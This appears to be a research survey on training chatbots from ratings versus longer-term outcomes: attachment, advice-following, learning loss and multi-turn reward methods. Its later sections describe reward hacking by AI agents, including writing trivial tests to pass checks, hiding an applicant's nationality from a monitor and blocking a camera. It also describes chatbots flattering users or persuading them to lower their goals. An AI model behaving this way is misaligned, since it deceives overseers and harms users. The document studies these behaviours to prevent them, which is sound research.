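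After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, this advantage had fallen to 4 points, as participants gradually tired of the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. The advantage averaged 7.4 points over the month, so ratings from the first session overstated it by about half.

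Attachment developed differently. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and the difference grew during the month. Participants' sense that the chatbot understood them declined over the same period, and declined faster with those versions. The researchers describe this pattern as wanting a chatbot more while liking it less.

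Despite these signs of attachment, four weeks of use did not discernibly improve participants' psychological and social health, so the higher ratings for warmth did not correspond to better health. Sadness at the end of a conversation may be a harm in itself, but people can also feel sad about losing something worthwhile. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

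Moderately warm versions scored highest for both appeal and attachment, while the warmest put people off. A developer who trained on these ratings could therefore end up with a chatbot that people become especially attached to, though it would not be the most effusive one.

Ratings also depended on which quality participants were asked about. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging and likeable, but the difference in helpfulness was only 0.2 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. That difference stayed stable over the month. A developer who asked only about helpfulness would have had no reason to train the model to be warmer.

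Participants who discussed personal and emotional topics rated the chatbot 4.3 points less helpful than those who discussed politics, but scored 8.6 points higher on reliance. The reliance measure included acting on the chatbot's advice, and a debate about government policy gives people little advice to act on, so the difference in reliance is less troubling than it may seem.

### Advice that people follow

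People may also show their approval of a reply by acting on it, though doing so may not make them better off. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, measured both people's choices and their well-being.

In one study, 2,302 people in the United Kingdom had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice. Even among those who considered their problem very severe, 62 percent did. But the well-being of the people who had discussed a problem did not differ from that of the control group.

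The headline figure makes the difference in advice-following look larger than it is, because 59.5 percent of the control group also reported following advice. The control group also talked to a chatbot, about hobbies, so the study can't show whether both groups would have felt worse without any conversation. It found that discussing a personal problem brought no additional benefit over a casual chat.

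Well-being right after the conversation was also misleading, but in the opposite direction. People who received personal advice felt temporarily worse than the control group, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem. Training on mood at that moment would have favoured conversations about hobbies, which left people no better off two weeks later.

The experiment also varied whether GPT-4o had access to personal details participants had provided. When it did, 77.7 percent of participants followed its advice, compared with 73.6 percent when it did not. Those who received personalised advice also reported higher well-being at the follow-up.

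### Practice scores and exam scores

Later outcomes are easier to measure in education, because a teacher can take the chatbot away and set a test. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, some students used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a tutor version with safeguards, and the rest had no AI. The tutor gave hints that teachers had helped prepare and avoided giving away the answer. All the students then took an exam on the same material without help.

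| Version | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% higher | About the same |

A student or developer might judge a tutor by practice scores, which are immediate evidence, although they are not ratings. Students using the safeguarded tutor scored higher than those using the ordinary chatbot, both in practice and on the exam. Students using the ordinary chatbot scored higher in practice than those who practised alone, but lower on the exam. A short-term measure can therefore be useful for choosing between two versions of a product but misleading about whether to use the product at all.

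The students misjudged their own results. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the safeguarded tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar loss among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. The half who could use an AI assistant finished the tasks slightly faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a quiz straight afterwards, they averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without AI.

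Participants who asked for explanations tended to learn more than those who delegated the coding, but they chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more anyway. A low quiz score makes little difference to a programmer who only wants to finish the task, unless they later have to find a mistake in the code by themselves.

### Benefits that last beyond the reply

Other studies found that people's favourable reactions to a chatbot were associated with benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a week-long experiment, the companion reduced loneliness consistently. The reductions were closely related to whether people felt heard, so asking them to rate that feeling might have identified the more beneficial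 conversations.

Participants also underestimated how much the companion would relieve their loneliness. People who make this error may undervalue a reply that helps them, which is the opposite of the overoptimistic shopper's mistake.

This result is consistent with the month-long study, because a conversation can make someone less lonely that evening without improving their social life. Effects may also differ between people. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that companions can improve long-term well-being for people who already have moderate social networks, but they warn that prolonged reliance could lead to emotional dependence.

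*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a semester-long randomised trial of Flourish, an app designed to support well-being. Loneliness declined in both groups but fell faster among people who had access to the app. The app also improved positive emotions but had no detectable effect on negative ones. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, however little they used it, so the benefit doesn't come from counting only the most enthusiastic users. However, an average benefit doesn't show whether the people who liked the app most gained the most from it.

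For training, whether a person's immediate rating predicts their later utility matters more than whether a product helps on average. In the earlier study of 200 shoppers, immediate ratings predicted utility for only one of the two chatbots.

The table compares the studies that paired a judgement or other short-term measure with a further outcome.

| Study | Design | Short-term measure | Outcome | Delay | Relation |
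|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Randomised, 800 people | Quality 0.46 points higher (scale 1 to 7) | Willingness to repair 0.49 points lower | None | Opposite |
| Sharma and colleagues | Observational, Claude users' feedback | Above-average thumbs-up rate | More potential for disempowerment | None | Opposite, if the potential leads to harm |
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Randomised, nearly 1,000 students in all groups | Practice score 48% higher | Exam score 17% lower | Same lesson | Opposite |
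| Bastani and colleagues, safeguarded tutor | Same experiment | Practice score 127% higher | Exam score about the same | Same lesson | Blind |
| Shen and Tamkin | Randomised, 52 programmers | No significant difference in speed | Quiz score 50% against 67% | Same session | Blind |
| Kirk and colleagues | Randomised, 2,028 people | Warm versions 7.4 points more engaging (scale 0 to 100) | No discernible health benefit from four weeks of use | Four weeks | Blind |
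| Luettgau and colleagues, advice or hobbies | Randomised, 2,302 people | 75.6% against 59.5% followed advice | No difference in well-being | Two to three weeks | Blind |
| Luettgau and colleagues, personalised or not | Same experiment | 77.7% against 73.6% followed advice | Higher well-being with personalisation | Two to three weeks | Agreed |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Several experiments, one lasting a week | People felt heard | Less loneliness | Up to a week | Agreed |

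In the three results where the outcome was the opposite of what people's preferences or performance would suggest, both were measured in the same sitting. The studies that waited weeks to measure the outcome found that ratings or choices either were unrelated to it or agreed with it. This may be a coincidence among so few studies, but the evidence that ratings mislead is stronger for intentions and test scores than for how people's lives were going a month later.

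### What caused the harm

If a study finds that using a chatbot harmed people, attributing the harm to training on ratings requires evidence that the training made a particular chatbot behaviour more common and that this behaviour caused the harm.

Most of these experiments test only the second link. The researchers produced the behaviour themselves, using written instructions in the live-chat study about conflicts and a steering vector in the month-long study. This helps isolate the effect of flattery or warmth on people, because the chatbots otherwise differ little. But it doesn't show why commercial chatbots flatter people. The flattery may come from the original training text, developers' instructions or ratings.

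Users also ask for much of what harms them. In Sharma and colleagues' data, people whose conversations risked distorting their value judgements almost always asked for the chatbot's verdict, for example on whether they were in the wrong. A chatbot trained only to follow instructions might give the same verdict. Similarly, a student can copy a solution from an ordinary chatbot whether or not it was trained on thumbs-ups.

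Some evidence supports the first link. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model on artificial conversations. The model was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored the reply with more potential for disempowerment higher. Training a policy on these scores would therefore reward such replies to some extent. The study with shoppers goes further because its two chatbots were trained on different signals. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update include no later outcomes for users.

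Changes that come with repeated use can also be mistaken for effects of a chatbot's design. Akbulut and colleagues asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had information from a survey, and a third had no personal information. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. If the researchers had followed only the group whose chatbot had a memory, they could easily have attributed to memory changes that also occurred without it.

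### Who stayed, for how long, and with which model

People who dislike a chatbot may leave a study before the final survey. In the advice experiment, about 95 percent of participants returned, with no sign that dropouts differed between groups. Even if none of the missing people in the advice groups had followed the advice and all of those in the control group had, people who discussed a problem would still have followed advice more often. The rates would be about 72 percent in the advice groups and 62 percent in the control group.

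Dropouts are a larger concern in studies that require daily use. In the month-long experiment, 89 percent completed the programme. Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a daily session, so their results cover only people willing to return five days in a row. Both studies paid participants or otherwise encouraged them to continue, while an ordinary user who found a chatbot tiresome would stop. The trials may therefore overstate how much such people would use a chatbot, although they may also miss the heaviest users, who talk to chatbots for hours.

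Akbulut and colleagues designed their study to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so a smaller change in well-being could have gone undetected. Such a change could still matter across millions of users.

Ethical safeguards also limit what these experiments can find. Luettgau and colleagues checked GPT-4o's messages before participants saw them and replaced potentially harmful ones. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such message. The finding of no lasting effect therefore applies to advice with these messages removed. Akbulut and colleagues similarly changed their chatbot's instructions after it heightened the emotional tone of conversations in a pilot.

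The delays are short compared with the time it takes to see the results of many decisions on which people seek advice. Three weeks may be enough to find out whether someone tried a new bedtime, but not whether they should have changed careers. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. A study that ended after the first month could have recorded the gains and missed much of the loss. Harms can also fade, as the drop in well-being after personal advice did.

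The models in these studies are older than those people use in late 2026. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4, the advice and conflict experiments used 2024 versions of GPT-4o, and the month-long study used Llama-3.1-70B. Newer models may give flattering or careless replies less often, so the 49 percent figure from the comparison of 11 models could be out of date. It is less clear that people's reactions to such replies have changed. If a chatbot tells someone they were right in a quarrel, there is no obvious reason they would be more willing to apologise because the words came from a newer model than GPT-4o.

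Kirk and colleagues evaluated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was warmer than the unmodified Llama in their experiment, but much less warm than the warmest version that participants used.

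## Rewarding longer stretches of interaction

Most of the studies above compared trained chatbots. Developers can also change the training reward so that it covers more of what follows a reply. They can label each reply by its later effects, judge whole conversations, or wait for results that arrive after the conversation ends. All of these methods require more resources than collecting thumbs-ups, and each introduces its own errors.

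### Labelling a reply by what follows

Zhang and colleagues, who gave the example of the ambiguous "football" query, compared two replies as usual but changed how they decided which was better.

1. The model responds to one request with both a direct answer and a clarifying question.
2. For each meaning the request could have, a simulated user with that meaning in mind answers the question.
3. The model gives each of these users a final answer.
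4. The researchers check how well the direct answer and the final answers match what each user wanted. The reply with the better average becomes the preferred one.

The training algorithm still optimises one reply at a time, so its γ is 0. But the label now also depends on the next turn, so it is closer to Q(s,a) than to the immediate utility u(s,a).

In the guess-or-ask example with γ = 1, simulating one more turn is enough to correct the choice from guessing to asking, because it raises the value of asking from 0.2 to 1.0 and leaves the value of guessing at 0.6.

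The simulator doesn't have to be exact to produce the right label. If it correctly assigns guessing a later value of 0, asking still scores higher as long as the simulator assigns it a later value above 0.4. The true value is 0.8, so the simulator could underestimate the benefit of asking by almost half. It can also get the value of guessing wrong, for example if too many simulated users mean the sport that the model guessed. The table shows the errors that produce a tie.

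| Simulated chance that the guess is right | Simulated chance that the answer after asking is right | Guess | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 90% (true) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Asking loses its advantage if either probability is off by 20 percentage points, or if both are off by 10 points in favour of guessing.

Errors in the other direction lead to needless questions. If the model uses the explanation correctly only 65 percent of the time, asking is worth 0.5 and guessing is better. But if the simulator's estimate is 75 percent, asking will appear to be worth 0.7, and the model will learn to ask when it should guess.

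Chance also affects the comparisons. When each reply is judged on a single conversation, asking a question wins only 45 percent of the time. Averaging three simulated conversations for each reply raises this to 76 percent.

### Simulating several turns

CollabLLM, the training method that Wu and colleagues developed, extends this idea to longer tasks. Each simulated user has a goal g, such as a particular article they want to write. The reward for reply m after conversation history h is the average score of the conversations that could follow:

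MR(m | h, g) = E[R\*(h, m, later turns | g)]

MR stands for "multiturn-aware reward". The score of a complete conversation, R\*, has three parts:

R\* ≈ task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

The first part, task success, compares the final result with a reference solution, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. The second part is a penalty of at most 1 for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets how steeply the penalty rises with that amount. For the third part, another language model rates qualities such as engagement from 0 to 1.

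Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so the researchers simulated at most w further turns. In their tests on document writing, looking ahead gave better results than rewarding the immediate reply, and w = 2 offered a good balance between benefit and computation.

One of their examples resembles the guess-or-ask problem. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately but assumes things the user didn't specify, such as that common words should be removed. The other asks about the user's requirements. The code got a higher score from a language model that rated immediate helpfulness. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The multiturn reward was much higher for the question.

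Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. They compared it with the original model and with a version they only instructed to ask questions. The last column below shows results for DPO with conversations generated during training.

| Task | Original model | Instructed to ask | Trained on simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to the target article, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
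| Code (percentage passing the tests) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics (percentage correct) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5 percent over the better baseline, but the absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. Interactivity improved by 46.3 percent, although the reward also included a language model's judgement of engagement.

Training also led the model to ask more unnecessary clarifying questions. Wu and colleagues gave the version trained on coding a separate set of ambiguous and clear questions. It asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16 percent for the original model, but it answered 72 percent of the clear ones directly, compared with 90 percent. If failing to clarify an ambiguous question counts the same as asking for clarification on a clear one, the trained model does better only when more than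 about a third of questions are ambiguous.

To test the assistants with people, the researchers recruited 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for short online tasks. Each worker wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and participants finished 10.4 percent sooner. CollabLLM users rated the quality of their documents 8.5 out of 10 on average. About 57 percent of them gave a rating between 9 and 10, compared with 39 percent of those who used the original model.

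The assistant that the researchers had merely instructed to ask questions took even longer than the original, and one participant complained that it kept repeating its questions. CollabLLM also asked at least one participant for information they had already given.

CollabLLM raised satisfaction, unlike the hindsight training that made simulated shoppers less satisfied. One likely reason is that a good question about an article helps within the same conversation, so the writer can take that benefit into account when rating. But all the ratings came during the chat or right after it, so they don't measure whether a personal statement later helped anyone get into university.

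The multiturn reward also requires a goal someone can specify and a result someone can check. A reference article or a correct answer provides both. Developers have no reference solution for a user who wants to know whether to leave a partner, so the reward would depend mostly on the judge's opinion.

### Comparing whole conversations

Another approach is to show a judge two complete conversations and ask which is better. Shani and colleagues (2024) extended RLHF from single replies to conversations in this way in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. The judge can read the later turns instead of having to predict them.

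Comparisons between long conversations are scarce. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that reading two long conversations takes annotators much longer than reading two replies. As a result, widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations that differ only in the last turn. These pairs give a reward model little training in detecting, for example, when a chatbot contradicts what it wrote four turns earlier.

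Li and colleagues produced the missing pairs automatically. They had language models continue the beginning of an existing conversation twice, playing both user and assistant. In one continuation, the assistant answered normally. In the other, the researchers secretly altered the user's instruction at each turn so that the assistant gave a worse answer. They labelled the normal continuation as better and added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones.

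The resulting reward model then chose the best of several replies at each of three turns. A judge preferred the finished conversations to those chosen by a reward model trained without the extra data, and this advantage generally grew with the number of candidate replies. But the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had also written the additional conversations, so it may have been biased towards its own standard of quality. The method also teaches only the differences that developers know how to create. They can easily make an assistant ignore an instruction, but making one that leaves the user slightly more dependent after each reply is harder.

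Comparing whole conversations doesn't show which replies deserve credit. Suppose a judge prefers a conversation with seven good replies and one careless one. An algorithm that rewards every reply in the preferred conversation also reinforces the careless one. Wu and colleagues make a related objection to methods such as Shani's, which learn from finished conversations without estimating what each reply contributed.

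### Dividing one score among the turns

In *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to infer each turn's contribution from a single final score. Their method, ITPO, needs no labels for individual turns.

1. The chatbot talks with simulated users, and each conversation receives an outcome score R between 0 and 1.
2. A second language model learns to predict these scores. For each token, the researchers compare the probability this model assigns with that of a fixed reference model. The logarithm of the ratio, multiplied by a constant, is the token's score. Training adjusts the second model until the sum over a conversation predicts R.
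3. Adding up the token scores within turn k gives the turn's score, sₖ.
4. In the normalised version, the turn's share of the outcome is wₖ = exp(sₖ/η) / Σexp(sⱼ/η), and its reward is wₖR.
5. A standard algorithm then trains the chatbot on these turn rewards.

η controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. A very small η gives all the credit to the highest-scoring turn, and a very large one splits it equally among the turns. With η = 1, a conversation with turn scores of 2, 1 and 0 and an outcome of 0.8 would give its turns rewards of about 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. If the first turn was a clarifying question, it gets most of the credit, whereas users of Meta's chat characters often gave the thumbs-up to the answer that followed such a question.

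The token scores changed erratically during training, but the turn scores settled quickly. In one tutoring example, the first reply, which resolved an ambiguity, ranked highest from the twentieth training step onward.

Wang and colleagues tested ITPO on mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical consultations, mainly using a small chatbot with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the results for one of their three training algorithms.

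| How the outcome score reaches the turns | Mathematics (% correct) | Documents (similarity) | Medical (diagnosis score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Every turn gets the full score | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random shares | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Shares chosen by a language model | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Shares learned by ITPO, normalised | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

In the medical task, rewarding the outcome accounts for nearly 40 points of improvement, and learning which turns deserve the credit adds another four. Dividing the credit among turns matters more in the document task. Wang and colleagues also report a 34.4 percent improvement in mathematics over giving every turn the full score, but the measure subtracts a penalty for length. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points, and the chatbot wrote less than half as much.

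Three experts also marked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. The normalised version matched 48 of the 64 labels, compared with about 16 expected from random choice. This shows that the scores resemble human judgements of reply quality. It is weaker evidence that they measure the effect of each reply, because the experts were reading transcripts and could also misjudge which turn changed the outcome.

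The formula's shares are always positive, so a harmful turn in a successful conversation still earns some reward. The formula also gives no reward to a good turn in a conversation that scores 0. The training algorithm partly corrects for both problems by comparing each turn's reward with the rewards for turns at the same point in other conversations.

### A longer horizon with the same ratings

A longer horizon helps only if the ratings the algorithm adds up are sound. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* shows this in an October 2026 experiment with a chatbot for clinical counselling. In single-turn training, the chatbot had picked up habits that its reward model scored highly. For example, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent.

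The researchers then tried training over several turns. The chatbot wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and its reward was the average of the reward model's scores for them. This seemed promising because the reward model now received the chatbot's earlier replies and might penalise the repetition.

Rewarding longer stretches of interaction didn't help enough. Scores on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, rose at first and then fell while the training reward kept rising. Some of the same habits appeared as before, including asking several questions at once and ending with a choice between options.

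If each rating equals utility plus an error, the average of four ratings equals average utility plus average error. An algorithm with a longer horizon can learn that a reply improves a later turn, but it cannot detect that the reward model overvalues a certain kind of question in every turn. The training reward in this experiment still came from judgements of individual replies. CollabLLM and ITPO instead score what the conversation achieved, such as a correct answer.

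A changing list of penalties did keep the MindEval scores high. Every few steps, another language model read a sample of replies, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and described them. A judge then lowered the reward for any conversation that matched one of these descriptions. This works for habits that a language model can spot in transcripts, but it would not detect advice that reads well and fails a month later. Because MindEval is a benchmark, neither the decline nor the improvement in its scores is evidence about patients' health.

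### Outcomes that arrive after the conversation

Developers may have to wait for an exam to see how well a tutoring chatbot worked, or for the monthly renewal to see how well a subscription service did. Hundreds of replies may precede one such result, so it is hard to tell from it how the model should write any particular reply. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) therefore uses short-term feedback to learn most of the behaviour and long-term feedback to choose a few settings.

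1. Developers use the plentiful short-term feedback to train a family of policies that differ in one setting, such as how much weight they give to harmlessness compared with helpfulness.
2. They assign users to these policies partly at random and record the probability of each assignment.
3. They wait for the long-term result, such as whether the user returns the following week.
4. They learn which setting works best for which kind of user.

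In the last step, they estimate the long-term reward of a rule π for choosing settings as:

(1/n) Σ [π(a|x)/p] r

Here x describes the user, a is the setting they received, p is the recorded probability of that setting, and r is the long-term result. If one in ten users received a setting, each of those users counts ten times in the estimate of what would happen if everyone had it.

Choosing between a few settings takes far less data than learning how to write. In a numerical example from Rastogi and colleagues, short-term feedback determines 49 of 50 parameters well, so only about 2 percent as many long-term observations are needed. They say this could shorten the wait from years to weeks. But detecting a rise in renewals from 50 to 52 percent still takes roughly 10,000 users for each setting.

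In one experiment, simulated users with roles such as "child" and "expert" had five-turn conversations with a chatbot. A language model scored each reply on its own and then the user's satisfaction with the whole conversation. The policy that chose a different balance of helpfulness and harmlessness for each role got the highest satisfaction scores. Optimising single replies did worse because some harmful replies were acceptable on their own but spoiled the conversation.

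In another experiment, the researchers used records from a video platform and changed which kinds of video the system promoted to which users. Their method raised the rate at which users returned but reduced clicks. However, the researchers calculated the return rate with a formula they had written, and the long-term rewards in their other experiments were simulated too. They cite the lack of public data covering several timescales as a limitation.

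The approach can only choose among the policies it has. If short-term feedback has trained all of them to guess, no setting will produce a chatbot that asks. The method also treats successive requests as independent draws, so it doesn't represent a user whose standards change after weeks of use. Like any method that uses a later measure as the reward, it assumes that this measure is a good surrogate for what happens afterward.

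Rastogi and colleagues consider weekly returns a more reliable sign of satisfaction than clicks and describe retention as what the platform ultimately cares about. But retention may not show that the user benefited. People in the live-chat experiment on personal conflicts said they were more likely to return to the flattering chatbot, so a reward for returning would favour flattery no matter how many months the developer waited to measure it. Recommender platforms' measures of "long-term value" had the same weakness. A retention reward would also count it as a failure if someone cancelled their subscription the day after the chatbot helped them find a job.

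### Testing goals against preferences

Developers who reward a chatbot over longer stretches of interaction need a way to check whether it now serves its users' long-term goals. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, created a benchmark for this, GoalPref-Bench, with 250 scenarios in which a user has a long-term goal and an immediate preference that conflicts with it. For example, someone may want to get fit without injury but strongly prefer extreme workouts.

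Qwen3-235B played both the assistant and the simulated user in a ten-round conversation. The assistant began by supporting the goal, and the simulated user objected in every round. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each of the assistant's replies still supported the goal.

The odds that the assistant sided with the immediate preference rose by about 42 percent per round. At that rate, an assistant that gave in 5 percent of the time in the first round would give in about 55 percent of the time by the tenth. The odds were also 4.6 times as high when the user's objections drew on invented personal experience as when they were generic. Giving the assistant a description of the user made no significant difference.

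A test of single replies could easily miss this. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models one-off requests for personal advice and found that adding a description of the user generally made the models more likely to question how the user saw the problem.

GoalPref-Bench is a limited measure of user utility because it can show that an assistant abandons a stated goal under pressure, but not whether the user ended up worse off. The researchers told the assistant that it could either hold its position or reconsider, so some of the changes may be reasonable responses to new arguments. Real users also rarely object ten times in a row. The researchers specified in the scenarios that the long-term goal is the one that counts, so the benchmark doesn't address whether a chatbot should put a user's long-term goals ahead of what they want in the moment.

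### Plans that work through the user

The main objection to a longer training horizon is that it also rewards a chatbot for manipulating the user into giving better ratings later, as in the example of the recommender system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

In the guess-or-ask example, the chatbot could also give a third reply that persuades the user to settle for an easier goal. The user is a little disappointed and rates this reply 0.2. The next answer meets the lowered standard and gets a rating of 0.8, but it is worth nothing by the user's original standard.

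| First reply | Rating now | Average rating next turn | Sum of ratings | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ask | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lower the goal | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Asking and lowering the goal have the same value under the algorithm's objective. Both give up 0.4 now for 0.8 later, so both become worthwhile when γ exceeds 0.5. An algorithm with γ = 0 would avoid the manipulation, but it would also never learn to ask.

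*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step reward hacking from multi-step reward hacking, in which a model can get the undeserved reward only by combining at least two steps. Multi-step reward hacking is harder to detect because each step may look harmless and an early step can make the later evaluation unreliable.

### Leaving foresight to an overseer

Their solution, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", separates looking ahead from optimising. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of:

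rᴵ(s,a) + rᴬ(s,a)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The algorithm's γ is 0, so rewards from later steps never count towards the current step. Any planning that training encourages therefore has to make sense to the overseer.

TAMER also combined greedy choice with a trainer who looks ahead, but Farquhar and colleagues use this combination to keep the agent from benefiting from long-term effects that the overseer hasn't approved. They prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, the immediate reward and the approval.

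They tested the method in three artificial environments, each with an opportunity to cheat over several steps.

| Environment | What ordinary training taught | What the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct but trivial tests that almost any program passes | Write tests that cover the problem |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide on it | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary, out of a monitor's sight | Decide without using nationality |
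| Push blocks into a box in a grid world, watched by a camera | Block the camera and score twice | Score once |

MONA avoided the cheating in all three. In the first, the researchers rewarded an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash for writing valid and correct tests, and then for passing them. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent wrote better programs despite a lower measured reward, so a developer who compared only the training rewards would have chosen the wrong agent.

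These environments show that a longer horizon can cause such behaviour, but the researchers designed them to make that behaviour possible. Evidence from chatbots is weaker. When Williams and colleagues trained on longer conversations, the runs were unstable and they found no significant increase in harm. In the counselling experiment, single-turn and multi-turn training taught some of the same bad habits. Those habits are rewarded within one reply, so MONA doesn't prevent them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't solve sycophancy, where a single flattering reply gets a high rating.

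MONA also lowers performance, because an agent that learns only what its overseer understands will miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In early 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because they considered the risks still limited. They developed it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

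In the three-reply example, the result depends on the overseer's forecast. If the overseer gives the question an approval of 0.8 and the other two replies 0, the question wins with a total of 1.0. If the overseer gives the question less than 0.4, the chatbot learns to guess. If the overseer can't tell the question from the manipulation and gives both the same approval, the chatbot learns to guess when that approval is below 0.4, and the manipulation scores as well as the question when it is above 0.4. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, better foresight led to better policies, but even noisy foresight could work well.

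Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step reward hacking can return when overseers approve an agent's actions based on how they turned out. Their method therefore conflicts with CollabLLM, which rewards a reply based on the results of simulated conversations that the same model continues. If lowering the goal pleased the simulated user and the judge two turns later, the first reply would be rewarded for it. Simulating the next turn helps the chatbot learn to ask questions, but it can also teach it to manipulate whoever scores the result.

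Overseers can still learn from experience in general. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that developers could spend heavily on forecasts, using prediction markets or entire research projects, as long as the reward for an action doesn't depend on what that action led to.

The forecast must also come from someone the reply can't mislead. A MONA agent still has an incentive to convince the overseer that its action will turn out well. If a chatbot exaggerates a television's features, an overseer who can check the product table will expect the customer to be disappointed, but one who reads only the conversation knows no more than the customer and may also be misled into approving the reply.
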